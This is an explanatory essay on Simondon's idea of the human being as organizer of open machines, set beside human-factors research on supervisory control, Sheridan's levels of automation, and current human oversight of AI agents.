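# Simondon's Human Coordinator and Human-Factors Research on Automation and Oversight

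## Automation and the human place beside it

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people once did with their own hands or judgement, including controlling other machines. A washing machine can fill, heat, turn, drain and spin unattended, but a person still has to sort the clothes, choose the programme and deal with a blocked drain. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have argued about the work that remains for people since the middle of the twentieth century, and the spread of artificial intelligence has made it a matter for legislators as well.

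In 1958 the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon held that the most advanced machines need a human being to organize them, much as an orchestra needs a conductor. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and technical systems work together, approached the human role in automation through equipment design. British and American psychologists built up the field during and after the Second World War, and much of what engineers and regulators now say about human control of machines goes back to it.

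### Simondon and the machines of the 1950s

Simondon (1924–1989) knew psychology, the discipline from which many human-factors researchers came, though his writing was nothing like theirs. He entered the École normale supérieure in Paris in 1946 and then taught at a secondary school in Tours, according to Éduscol, the French education ministry's site for teachers. He took degrees in philosophy and psychology, and spent most of his university career in psychology. Crevoisier and Widmaier (2023) list his posts in *Dossier Simondon*. At Poitiers he taught psychology, including social psychology for the law faculty, and set up a laboratory of experimental psychology. The Sorbonne appointed him in 1963 and gave him a chair in psychology in 1965. In Paris he also founded and ran a laboratory of "general psychology and technology", which Cairn.info's *Gilbert Simondon* places in the rue Serpente.

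He completed two doctoral theses in 1958. The main one was about how anything, whether a crystal or a living creature, comes to be an individual. The supplementary one became the book *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958). Simondon used "technical object" to mean a made thing considered by how it works and how it developed, regardless of what people use it for. He thought a spring-driven motor had more in common with a crossbow than with a steam engine, even though we call the motor and the steam engine "engines" because both drive things.

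Simondon was writing when self-regulating machines were spreading through industry. Such machines depend on feedback, in which the results of a machine's action return to it as information and change what it does next. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, switches the heating on when the room is cold, and switches it off when the room is warm enough. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the general study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea was feedback, which let people describe a thermostat, an anti-aircraft gun tracking its target and a hand reaching for a cup in the same terms.

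Simondon took cybernetics seriously. He organized a colloquium on the concept of information at Royaumont in 1962 and, as Crevoisier and Widmaier record, introduced Wiener there. But he did not accept Wiener's picture of a society that regulates itself as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature. *Introduction to Simondon*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, explains the disagreement through a 1965 text. Simondon argued there that large technical interventions in an industrial society have delayed effects that nobody can strictly calculate, and that these can upset the whole society. He still wanted everyone to understand self-regulation. In *El modo de existencia de los objetos técnicos* (2018), a Spanish printing of the book's introduction, he wrote that a child should know what self-regulation is just as it knows the theorems of mathematics.

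Simondon distrusted the word "automation," which was still new. He used it for a form of industrial organization whose meaning was more economic or social than technical. This organization exploited automatism, a machine's capacity to run a fixed sequence without information from outside. He ranked automatism rather low as a technical achievement, because an engineer who makes a machine automatic has to give up many of the other things it could have done.

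Simondon's best illustration comes from cars. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, he complained that some manufacturers fitted powered controls where the driver's own strength was more than enough. Some even removed the hand crank, the back-up way to start the engine, and advertised its absence as modern. The engine then depended entirely on electricity stored in the battery. This was a technical complication, but the makers sold it as a simplification. Most drivers were arguably glad to be rid of the crank, and Simondon granted that hard starting had unpleasant associations. I think this objection leaves him with a more limited point, that more automation can make a machine more convenient for the buyer while lowering its technical quality.

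Simondon did not object to advanced machines. The calculating machines of his day could extract cube roots or translate a simple text with a small vocabulary, and he regarded them as more than automata because people could set up their circuits for many different tasks. He was irritated by the way educated people talked about machines. He observed that someone who would never credit a painted figure with a will of its own will happily speak of machines that threaten mankind. At other times, the same person may treat machines as merely useful matter. Simondon traced both habits to a confusion about automatism. People imagined that machines would become more perfect as they became more self-sufficient, and they either longed for this or feared it.

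### The origins of human-factors research

Human-factors researchers began with accidents and overloaded crews. During the Second World War, an alarming number of American B-17 bombers were crashing on landing. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the switches for the landing flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side, so a pilot under stress could easily confuse them. The obvious remedy is a different switch, and it became characteristic of the field to examine the equipment when competent people keep making the same mistake.

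Psychologists did some pioneering work on human factors in equipment during the First World War, then almost entirely dropped it after the armistice. The encyclopedia article *Engineering Psychology* attributes its revival to radar, sonar, fast high-altitude aircraft and air traffic control centres, whose demands often went far beyond what human senses, brains and muscles could manage. At Cambridge, a group under Frederick Bartlett started work in 1939 on the design of equipment for aircraft and armoured vehicles. One of its members, Norman Mackworth, studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. The history published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) counts this work among the earliest experimental studies of human factors in equipment design. In May 1945 the American military set up a psychology branch at Wright Field in Ohio, under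 Paul Fitts.

The demand continued in peacetime. In *World War II and other historical influences*, Waterson (2011) shows how collaboration with industry and the post-war drive for productivity helped to form the Ergonomics Research Society in Britain, where "ergonomics" became the usual name for much the same field.

Aviation remained one of the field's main areas of study. Another was process control, the running of plants that produce something continuously, such as chemicals or electricity, from a control room. A third was remote manipulation, in which a person moves a mechanical arm in a place too dangerous for people, such as behind a radiation shield or on the sea floor. The central figure in all of these is the operator, the person who runs a machine or watches over it while it works. A driver who has switched on cruise control is still the operator of the car, although the car now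 holds its own speed.

By the 1980s the operator's job had changed a good deal. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report for the US National Research Council, defined the concern of human factors as "the compatibility of people and equipment in technological systems" and divided its history since the war into three waves:

- Researchers at first concentrated on displays and controls, and on what people can see, hear and reach. Their results went into tables in design handbooks.
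- They then turned to the whole control loop, on the grounds that a pilot and an aircraft constantly act on each other and that nobody can analyse either one separately.
- The computer brought the third wave. It could do the controlling itself, while a person directed and oversaw it, an arrangement that engineers call supervisory control.

The report's contributors, nine experts who met for two days in Florida in February 1983, knew how to design systems of the first two waves but called themselves "neophytes" at this third kind. They knew little about how best to divide functions between people and computers, or about how errors arise between them. Government and industry were adopting the technology anyway.

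The sponsors of the committee behind the report included NASA and the research offices of the American navy, air force and army. The field's clients flew aircraft and wanted to know how to build the next one, which helps to explain why its researchers produced experiments, models and checklists. Simondon had no such client. He wanted to reform a whole culture's understanding of machines, and he tested none of his claims about people at work as a laboratory in Cambridge or at Wright Field would have.

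### What is left for the person

In *Les hommes et les technologies* (1995), the French psychologist Pierre Rabardel describes what he calls the residual view of human work, in which people receive whatever tasks engineers have not yet managed to automate. He illustrates it with a joke pilots tell about the aircraft of the future, whose cockpit will have places for a man and a dog. The dog is there to stop the man touching the controls, and the man is there to feed the dog. Rabardel also cites an account of how this view developed. Designers first aimed at complete autonomy and kept operators only for the decisions they could not yet hand over. Later they brought the operator back in as "a necessary evil" whose errors they had to limit. After that, some of them started to build tools to help the operator decide.

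The joke exaggerates, because the work left to people has been hard to eliminate. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Even an electric power network, an example Bainbridge borrowed from earlier work, needs people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve it.

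When a machine does the work, several roles may remain for the person. For Simondon, the person's role was to coordinate, standing among several machines and making them able to work together. For the engineer Thomas Sheridan, it was to supervise a computer by giving it instructions, watching what it does and correcting it. Designers who trust the machine in normal conditions often want someone present to take over in an emergency. If an action is serious or hard to undo, the person may have to approve it before the machine can go ahead. A person may also have to answer for the result, as a ship's captain does even when the autopilot was steering.

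An airline captain may do all of these in one flight, so they are easy to confuse, but they require different things. Taking over requires practised manual skill and perhaps a few seconds' notice. Approving requires time to read and enough knowledge to refuse. An organization can make someone answerable for a result simply by writing it into a job description, even if that person had no means of changing the result.

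### Why the question is pressing in 2026

For most of the period since 1958, the machine in question was an autopilot, a chemical plant or a power station, with a known task and a trained operator. In 2026 it is increasingly an AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. An agent asked to arrange a trip, for example, can compare trains, book a hotel, pay for both and put the dates in a calendar. Agents now finish long tasks alone, especially in software work. The person who set the goal may see only the outcome and will often not know in advance which steps the agent will take, whereas the owner of the washing machine can read the whole sequence off the dial.

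Governments have responded by asking for human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Someone has to monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe. For example, a radiologist might read an AI-generated report on a patient's scan and correct its mistakes before anyone acts on it. A colleague who notices an error by chance has done something useful, but an organization that relies on such luck has no oversight in this sense, because it hasn't assigned or trained anyone to do the job.

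Gaube and colleagues treat research on human oversight of AI as a direct continuation of research on automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. They also think that AI systems raise new difficulties, including their opacity, their ability to act by themselves over several steps and the way their performance can drift over time. In the earlier studies they survey, overseers miss wrong outputs, or notice them but fail to intervene effectively, and sometimes introduce errors and biases of their own. They consider oversight worst when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it, because this creates an illusion of control. They say that researchers do not yet understand the conditions under which oversight works. Legislators have therefore required something that nobody can reliably specify, which is uncomfortably close to the position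 Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984.

### Two literatures that seldom meet

Simondon and the human-factors researchers hardly cite each other, so any debate between them is a reconstruction. The exceptions come largely from ergonomics in France and its neighbours. Rabardel discusses Bainbridge and lists two works by Simondon in his bibliography. An article on Rabardel's ideas, *Instrumented activity and theory of instrument of Pierre Rabardel*, draws on Simondon for the claim that people's surroundings help determine what they do. *Laboreal*, a Porto journal about work, reprinted Simondon's introduction in Spanish in 2018.

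Even Rabardel's work connects only partly with Simondon's. In his introduction, Rabardel objects to the phrase "technical object" because it contains no reference to human beings, and he proposes "anthropotechnical" instead. He does not mention Simondon there, although Simondon had made the phrase central to a book and insisted in its opening pages that machines contain human reality, in the form of human gestures fixed in working structures. The two men may have held the same view of technical objects and differed only over the term, but this is an inference that neither of them drew.

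When Simondon denied that the human being is the overseer of "a troop of slaves", he was attacking the wish to keep machines in servitude for fear that they might rebel. Shared words can also make the line sound like a criticism of supervisory control, but he wrote it some twenty-five years before Sheridan and Hennessy's report.

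## Simondon: the human being as organizer of open machines

Simondon opens *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* with an attack on people he calls idolaters of the machine. They measure a machine's perfection by its automatism, and they expect that, with enough of it, all machines could eventually join up into one, a machine made of machines, with nobody needed to connect them. Simondon thought they had technical progress the wrong way round. His own argument fills only a paragraph, and it has four steps:

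1. An engineer who makes a machine automatic gives up many of its possible uses.
2. A machine becomes technically more perfect as its working leaves more room for outside information to make a difference. Simondon calls this room the margin of indeterminacy, and he calls a machine that has it an open machine.
3. Because open machines respond to information, they can work together in a technical ensemble, a set of machines such as a factory or a rail network. More automatism would not achieve this.
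4. An ensemble of open machines needs a human being as its permanent organizer.

The paragraph gives no specific machine as an example, but traffic lights can illustrate its steps because cities use both simple and adjustable ones. The simple signal has a timer that gives the main road thirty seconds of green and the side road twenty, day and night. The adjustable signal has a sensor under the road that detects waiting cars, and it accepts new timings from a control room.

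### What automatism costs

The simple signal's lamps and wiring could run many other patterns, such as holding a green light for an ambulance, giving children longer to cross outside a school, or flashing amber at three in the morning. The timer rules them out. Simondon's claim that making a machine automatic sacrifices "many of its functional possibilities and many of its possible uses" therefore holds for this signal.

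Automatism in Simondon's sense excludes information from outside, so the traffic signal with the sensor is less automatic than the simple one, even though it needs less human attention from hour to hour. In ordinary speech it would be the more automatic of the two, because it responds to a queue of cars by itself, whereas somebody has to adjust the simple one by hand. Simondon's criticism of automatism is therefore not directed at machines that act by themselves, and it does not apply to much of what people now call autonomy.

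The sacrifice may also be worth making. A timer is cheap, has no sensor to fail, and works well at a junction where the traffic never varies. Simondon can accept this, because he regarded the reasons for automating as mostly economic or social. He distinguished technical perfection from usefulness. He pointed out that a 1910 car engine was better than a 1956 one for some purposes, since it could run very hot without seizing, and that fishermen were still using old engines taken from scrapped cars. He still considered the later engine more advanced.

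### The margin of indeterminacy

Simondon took a close interest in information theory, and its elementary arithmetic supports his claim that a machine can receive information only if something in its working is undetermined. In the theory that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948, a message carries information only by selecting among several possibilities. If a machine can respond in *n* different ways, a message can make a difference of at most log₂ *n* bits to what it does. A traffic signal with eight possible lengths of green can take in up to three bits each time it changes. The simple signal has only one possible length, and log₂ 1 is zero, so the number of cars waiting cannot affect it.

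The same reasoning lies behind Simondon's remark, which Barthélémy quotes in *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, that the notion of a perfect automaton is "contradictory". Such a machine would have no margin of indeterminacy, meaning that every step of its working would be fixed in advance. Yet people also imagine it receiving, interpreting and sending information, which would require it to respond to what happens. The idolaters' machine of machines would need both properties.

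This shows that a machine needs some margin to respond to anything, but not that more margin is always better. A signal whose timing varied at random would have a huge range of possible states and would be dangerous. Outside information, not chance, should determine which state the machine enters.

Simondon partly allows for this. He writes of "a certain margin", and his account of the calculating machines of the 1950s is more careful than his general statements. He says that programming such a machine limits its margin of indeterminacy. While it is set to extract cube roots, for example, it cannot translate a sentence. This conflicts slightly with his statement, in the same passage, that machines are most perfect at their "maximum openness", unless he means their openness before anyone gives them a task.

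### How open machines form an ensemble

Suppose a city wants drivers who leave one junction on green to find the next light green as well. Engineers can arrange this with simple timers by giving every signal along the road the same cycle and starting each one a few seconds after the one before it. The signals then work together without exchanging any information, which looks like a counterexample to Simondon.

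Signals on fixed timers are a counterexample only while nothing changes. If the timers drift apart or a burst water main closes a lane, the pattern no longer suits the street, and somebody has to come and reset the signals. Even the original arrangement depended on a small margin of indeterminacy, since the installers had to be able to choose when each cycle began. They used this margin once and then closed it. Adjustable signals keep it open, so a control room can restore the pattern while traffic is moving. Automatism can therefore hold an ensemble together in constant conditions, but the machines have to be open when conditions change.

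Simondon would probably not have called the row of timers an ensemble. In another passage that Barthélémy quotes, he says that a true ensemble is "a network of technical individuals in a relation of interconnection", and does not merely use complete machines. He uses "technical individual" to mean, roughly, a whole machine, as opposed to one of its parts or a group of machines. He adds that a way of thinking that uses machines without letting information pass between them is only a philosophy of human power.

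Simondon's examples of networks come from transport. In a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier (2023) reprint in *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)*, he says that a port, a railway traffic control centre and an airfield control tower inspire a particular kind of respect because they are key points of a network, not because of the prestige of the equipment inside them. People also coordinate machines all day in these places, which makes them good cases for the last step of his argument.

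### From the ensemble to the organizer

An open machine can work in several ways, and the best way depends on the other machines around it. For example, how long a traffic light should stay green at one junction depends on how many cars the next junction can absorb. Somebody has to consider both junctions, because the right timing can't be worked out from the first light alone. This seems to be the reasoning that leads Simondon from open machines to "man as permanent organizer and as a living interpreter".

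The hard case for Simondon is one in which machines exchange information directly, and he addresses it with an example from electronics. An oscillator is a circuit that produces a regular electrical beat, and a "pilot" oscillator can send pulses that keep a second one in time with it. No person carries the message, but Simondon says a person regulates the margin of indeterminacy so that the two circuits can exchange as much information as possible. Somebody has to find the right amount because the pulses will not shift the second oscillator's beat if it has too little margin, and any stray disturbance will shift it as well if it has too much.

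This example shows that somebody has to set up the exchange, but not that the person has to stay, though Simondon describes the role as "permanent". In the introduction, he gives two reasons for staying. Machines need maintenance while they work, and the human presence among them is "a perpetual invention", which implies that no arrangement remains right for good. Later in the book he adds that no single machine contains all machines, whereas a person's thought can take them all in. He then compares human memory with machine memory to explain why the organizer has to be a living being.

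Even so, the introduction gives this step much less support than the others. In many cities, a computer now retimes the traffic signals from minute to minute, doing much of the work once done by someone in the control room. People are left to decide what the system is for, such as whether a pedestrian's wait should count as much as a driver's. Simondon did include this in the organizer's role. *Book Symposium on The Philosophy of Simondon* quotes him as saying that a machine should depend on a human being for its unity, its link with other technical things and its "finality", or purpose. But a council can decide on a purpose in an afternoon, and that does not obviously make it a permanent organizer.

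### The overseer and the conductor

Simondon describes the organizer through two contrasting images, and he rejects one of them, the overseer of a troop of slaves. The French word is *surveillant*, a person who keeps watch, which the 1980 English translation renders as "supervisor". Simondon doesn't explain how an overseer works, but the contrast suggests someone who stands outside the work. Such an overseer has to know whether each slave is working and how to make him continue, but he doesn't need to understand the task from the inside. He gives the slaves orders, and how they respond to one another interests him only if it slows them down or leads to a revolt.

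Simondon's preferred image of the human organizer is the conductor of an orchestra. The conductor can direct the musicians only because he interprets the piece as they do, and as intensely. He sets the tempo, but what he hears from the players affects his decisions. Most importantly, the players affect each other's interpretation through him. If the oboist lingers over a phrase, the conductor may hold back the strings. The strings then adjust to the oboe without having to work out how themselves.

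A conductor changes his own decisions in response to the performance and makes each part responsive to the others. An overseer could have perfect control over fifty slaves without doing either. This difference is why Simondon places the human being "among the machines that work with him" and later says that technical life "does not consist in overseeing machines" but in existing at their level and taking charge of the relations between them.

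The comparison with a conductor has limits. Musicians can read the score and form a view of it, but machines do not. Simondon would have insisted on this difference, since he regarded the robot with an inner life as a product of the imagination. Some orchestras also don't need a conductor. In Moscow in the 1920s, the members of the orchestra Persimfans played without one by watching and listening to each other. The comparison is therefore more useful for explaining what a good organizer does than for showing that an ensemble must have one.

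Near the end of the book, Simondon writes that to command a machine is still to remain outside it, when commanding means setting off a sequence that the maker has prepared for that purpose. A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing commands the signal in this sense. The lights change because of her, but she knows only what goes in and what comes out. The engineer who decides how long the signal should wait after somebody presses the button has a different relation to it. Simondon was writing about the alienation of factory workers, but the condition makes his remark applicable to anyone whose authority over a machine is limited to pressing a button.

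Simondon gives perhaps his clearest definition of the role in a passage printed after the bibliography in the revised French edition of *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques* (2012). He says that the human being's true nature is to invent technical objects and to solve problems of compatibility between the machines in an ensemble, not to carry tools, which would make the human being the machine's competitor. He writes of the human being's relation to machines, "Plus qu'il ne les gouverne, il les compatibilise" ("more than he governs them, he makes them compatible").

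The mention of tools refers to a history that Simondon sketches in the introduction. Before machines, craftsmen carried the tools and did the work that machines do now. When machines took over the tools, people felt replaced and for a time saw the machine as their adversary. Simondon thought this rivalry was ending, because in the ensembles of the twentieth century people could have a place between machines, and so one they had never had to share with them.

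Simondon had already used "compatibility" for problems inside a single machine, which makes the term less vague than it sounds. In the book's first chapter, which the University of London has put online as *Genesis of the Technical Object* (2026), he describes how early engine builders designed each part as a complete unit and then had to protect the parts from one another. They added fins to the cylinder head to carry off heat. In later engines, the fins also act as ribs that stop the head from buckling under the pressure of the gas. The head can therefore be thinner, and a thinner head cools better. A single structure now meets two requirements that had conflicted. Simondon's use of the same word for machines in an ensemble suggests that the coordinator does something similar on a larger scale, although he can rarely merge two machines and has to work on the relations between them.

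### Interpreting, adjusting and inventing

Simondon calls the human being an interpreter, an organizer, a coordinator and an inventor, often within a few lines, without saying where one role ends and the next begins. These roles involve at least three distinct tasks. His example of a port can illustrate the differences, though the details that follow are not his.

Interpreting means working out what the state of one machine implies for another. Suppose a crane unloads thirty containers an hour from a ship, and each train leaving the port carries sixty. Somebody has to translate the crane's rate into a train every two hours before the railway can plan with it. To do this, they need to know both machines, and in particular how they affect each other. In *MEOT* (2017), an extract from a later English translation, named here by the initials of the French title, Simondon calls the habit of looking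 after such relations as well as the use of each machine the "technological attitude". He adds that people don't acquire this attitude by studying one machine closely, or even by dealing with several in succession. He compares this to knowing foreigners: someone who has met them only as a host or a customer has seen them in relation to himself, and begins to understand them when he sees how they deal with one another.

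Adjusting means using the margin the machines already have. The coordinator at the port can slow the crane or ask for more frequent trains. Setting the oscillator's margin and programming a calculating machine are also adjustments. The coordinator can adjust machines only within the limits their designers left open, so he depends on decisions other people made years earlier. If the crane has one speed and the railway one timetable, he may understand the problem completely but be unable to do anything about it.

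At that point someone has to invent something. The port might build a yard where containers can wait, so that the crane and railway no longer need to keep pace with each other. The shipping container is itself a larger example. It came into commercial use in the 1950s, while Simondon was writing, and it made ships, cranes, lorries and railway wagons compatible by giving them all the same box to handle. Each of these machines gained much from the container only once the others had changed too. Simondon was interested in inventions with this structure. In a passage that Crevoisier and Widmaier include, he compares them to a vault, which is stable only when it is complete, so its builder has to anticipate the whole before it can support itself.

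These tasks differ in how often they arise and in what they demand. Someone in a busy control room interprets continually, adjusts several times an hour, and may never invent anything. The person who designs a new arrangement might spend a year on it and never sit in the control room. Simondon wanted one figure to do all of this, a "permanent inventor and coordinator", and the likeliest candidate he found was the organization engineer, whom he called a kind of sociologist or psychologist of machines. Permanent invention is more plausible as a requirement for readiness than as a literal job description, meaning that an ensemble should always have someone available who can rearrange it when no existing setting will do.

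This difference affects how one reads Barthélémy's glossary, which puts the emphasis elsewhere. In the entry on alienation, he explains that machines in the new ensembles can work autonomously and take over the position of tool-carrier. The human being then rises above that position, "taking on the task of repairing and overseeing the machines". This is surprising because Simondon denied that technical life consists in overseeing machines.

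Barthélémy may only mean looking after the machines, without the coercion that Simondon's image implies. He is also answering a different question, which is how workers could stop being the auxiliaries of machines, and repair and oversight would be a great improvement for a worker who now spends the day feeding parts into a press. Some disagreement remains, though. In Barthélémy's account, the machines do their work and the person attends to them when necessary, whereas in Simondon's introduction the machines cannot form an ensemble without the person, who is active while everything is running well. A coordinator works on the relations between machines, so he could not do his job one machine at a time, as someone who repairs and oversees them could.

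### Has Simondon built the conclusion into his terms?

An engineer who admires automatic looms might suspect that Simondon's case for a human organizer rests only on how he defines his terms. If "technically perfect" simply means "having a margin of indeterminacy", then the claim that open machines are more perfect is true but uninformative. If an "open" machine is one that leaves matters for somebody to settle, then an ensemble of open machines needs somebody by definition.

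Simondon's first chapter strengthens this suspicion, because he describes technical progress there as a movement towards closure, in which a machine becomes more coherent and more independent of its surroundings. His main example is the radio tube. In the triode, an early tube, a heated electrode gives off electrons, a second electrode collects them, and a grid between the two controls the flow, so that a small change of voltage on the grid produces a large change in the current. The grid and the collecting electrode also affected each other directly, which could cause unwanted oscillation. Engineers put a screen between them, and later added another grid to deal with a side effect of the screen. Simondon praises these steps as real progress, yet he says that the primitive triode has "a greater degree of indetermination than modern electronic tubes". The triode ought to be more perfect than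 the later tubes by the standard of his introduction.

The same example contains the best reply, although Simondon does not draw it out in the chapter. The engineers removed indeterminacy from between the parts of the tube, where it only caused trouble, and this made the tube much more responsive to the outside signal. Simondon reports that adding the screen raised the tube's amplification from between 30 and 50 to about 200, and that the control grid became almost purely a control grid. Users did lose some control, because they could regulate some early triodes by varying the heating voltage but could hardly do so with the later tubes. Overall, though, the machine became more closed inside and more open at its input. If "open" means sensitive to outside information, the introduction and the first chapter can both be right, since they concern indeterminacy in different places in the machine.

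On this reading, an engineer can also check how open a machine is by asking how much of its behaviour depends on outside information, and may find that a new model with more parts and features responds to less of it than the old one did. The claim that machines need a margin to work together in changing conditions is then empirical, and a case like the row of traffic lights could have refuted it. The word "perfect" is harder to defend, because the owner of a sealed smoke alarm need not agree that a more adjustable one would be better engineered. Simondon would do better to drop the word and say only that anyone who wants machines to work together has reason to prefer open ones.

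Simondon's argument for a human organizer depends on machines being open to information, so "open" has to keep that sense throughout. Barthélémy, for instance, defines the open machine differently, as one that integrates its surroundings into its own working. He cites the Guimbal turbine, a small hydroelectric turbine whose generator sits in oil inside the water pipe, so that the water that drives it also cools it. This sort of openness gives a coordinator nothing to do.

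If an open machine is defined as one that is sensitive to outside information, the charge of circularity also fails against Simondon's claim that the human being is the organizer of open machines. The definition does not refer to human beings, and the information may come from another machine, as it does with the two oscillators. Simondon therefore has to show separately that a machine could not do the organizing.

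## Sheridan: supervisory control and levels of automation

Sheridan, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began studying the human role through work on a problem with mechanical arms. After the Second World War, engineers built arms that copied the movements of an operator's hand on the other side of a radiation shield. The operator could see at once what each movement did. This method fails when the arm is on the moon and the operator is on Earth, because a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way. An operator who closes the arm's fingers on a rock sees nothing happen for more than two and a half seconds, and by then the rock may have slipped out.

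William Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the far end to make limited decisions on its own while a person supervised it from Earth. The delay would remain, but it would matter only when the person gave a new instruction or waited for a report, because the computer could deal with a slipping rock on the spot.

### Taking a nut off a bolt

In the following decade Sheridan applied the idea to undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were working close to the limits of the human body, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. Fixed automation could not replace them, because many underwater jobs are different each time, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do such jobs alone.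 Supervisory control was a compromise in which the computer would do the parts of a job that people could specify in advance, and a person would do the rest.

At MIT, T. L. Brooks was building a system of this kind, called SUPERMAN, for a thesis. One of its programs takes a nut off a bolt. The operator first guides the arm to the nut by hand and presses a button to record the position. The arm then grips the nut with a set force, gives it half a turn and pulls. If the pull meets more than a set resistance, the nut must still be on the bolt, so the arm moves back, lets go and starts again. If the resistance is lower, the nut has come free, and a second program puts it in a box.

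The operator does not have to count the turns because the computer detects when to stop. This is more than automatism in Simondon's sense, since outside information affects what the arm does, though Sheridan did not describe it in those terms. The operator can retake control of the arm at any time by pulling on the control stick, or halt it with a stop button.

### The manager and the staff

The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy that Sheridan and Hennessy credit to Ferrell and Sheridan. A manager gives staff general directions, and the staff work out the details and then summarize the results for the manager. How closely the manager has to follow the work depends on how intelligent the staff are. A computer between a person and a machine can do the same job as the staff. It turns an instruction such as "keep the tank at 80 degrees" into hundreds of small adjustments, and it condenses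 thousands of readings into one line on a screen. One person can then direct several machines, since none needs continuous attention.

Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish a strict sense of supervisory control from a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer senses the results of its own actions and corrects them, with only general authorization from the supervisor. The looser sense also covers a computer that only digests data for display, or that expands a command into detailed steps without checking the results. The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind she is using, because she receives all her information through the computer in both cases. She would find out when something went wrong, since a computer that only expands commands would, for example, keep turning a nut that had already come off.

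A manager who reads summaries has to decide how much to trust them. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whether or not it deserves trust. An operator who distrusts a sound system wastes time checking it, and beyond some point would do better to work without it. Sheridan and Hennessy also cite work from 1982 in which relative novices trusted a computer program too readily, handing it a task despite readily available evidence that they did it better and faster themselves.

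### The supervisor's functions

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions. Applied to the nut and bolt, they would look like this:

- **Planning.** The supervisor decides which nuts have to come off and in what order.
- **Instructing.** She records the positions and sets the forces. Sheridan elsewhere calls this programming, and in an example like this one it is close to teaching.
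- **Monitoring.** She watches the arm at work and makes small adjustments, such as raising the grip on a slippery nut.
- **Intervening.** She stops the program and takes over the arm when a nut jams.
- **Learning.** She notices that rusted nuts jam often, and plans the next dive accordingly.

The supervisor's functions operate on different timescales. Monitoring and small adjustments happen from moment to moment. Less often, the supervisor intervenes, which usually leads to new instructions. Lessons from experience reach the planning stage only after a long delay. Most of the job therefore consists of work other than intervening.

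In *Automation*, a short essay on the state of the field, Sheridan lists a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosing deserves its own place because it takes a different kind of knowledge. A warning light can indicate that the pressure in a tank is too high, but the supervisor still has to find out whether a valve has stuck or the sensor has failed. If she gets the cause wrong, she will probably intervene wrongly.

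Sheridan and Hennessy give two reasons why a person should do this work. First, engineers in 1984 generally believed that people were far better than any computer at running a complex plant in unusual conditions, partly because nobody could define a good outcome in equations. This reason weakens as computers improve. Second, they write that supervisory systems "can never be completely closed", because the supervisor must be able to set new subgoals. This reason does not depend on how capable the computer is. It resembles Simondon's claim that a machine depends on a human being for its purpose, and the same objection applies.

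Sheridan did not assume that supervising was inherently good work. His essay gives a long list of things that alienate people from automated work, most of which Simondon would have recognized. They include distance from the task, loss of control to central management, declining skill and a "sense of enslavement".

### The ten levels

*The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), explains that Sheridan thought almost every real system was somewhere between manual and automatic, though people tend to think of a system as one or the other. Sheridan and Verplank had ranked the cases in between on a scale of ten levels of automation. The second column of the table below follows the later version that Hawley and colleagues adapt from Sheridan's 1992 book, and the third lists what each level leaves to the person before anything happens.

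| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Choose from the full list |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choose from the short list |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Follow the suggestion or ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | Veto |
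| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Nothing |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | Nothing |

Suppose the pressure is rising in a tank at a chemical plant, and the right response is to close the valve that feeds it. At level 2, the computer shows the operator everything she could do: close the feed valve, open a relief valve, turn down the heater, or shut down the plant. She picks the feed valve and closes it herself. At level 5, the computer proposes closing the feed valve and closes it only if she approves. If she has gone to fetch a colleague, the valve stays open and the pressure keeps rising.

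At level 7, the computer closes the valve immediately and then notifies her. She can reopen it, but the plant has already lost production, needlessly if the sensor was faulty. At level 10, the computer closes the valve without notifying her. She may find out an hour later, when another part of the plant runs short of material.

Which of these is best depends largely on how much time there is and how much harm a mistake would do. If the pressure takes an hour to become dangerous, waiting for approval at level 5 adds little risk. If it takes twenty seconds, requiring approval relies on the operator being at her station. If she is absent, the system does not act at level 5 but does at level 6.

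The scale also mixes two questions. Up to level 7, the levels differ mainly in who decides, and from level 7 to level 10 they differ only in who finds out what was done. A designer might reasonably want to settle the two separately. The scale also doesn't measure how capable a machine is. A spring-loaded safety valve, which opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, belongs at level 10, while a program that can diagnose a hundred faults but only offers advice is at level 4.

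For the same reason, the scale cannot distinguish Simondon's open machines from his closed ones. A traffic light on a fixed timer and one that responds to waiting cars both change without anyone's approval, so both are at level 10. Neither man makes this comparison, but it follows from their definitions.

### Sharing a task and trading it

The levels describe single decisions, such as closing a valve. Much of what operators do is continuous, like steering, and for this Sheridan and Verplank distinguished between sharing and trading control. A person and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and the computer can then lighten the person's load or extend what the person can do. They *trade* control when they work on the task at different times, and the computer can then serve as a back-up or replace the person altogether.

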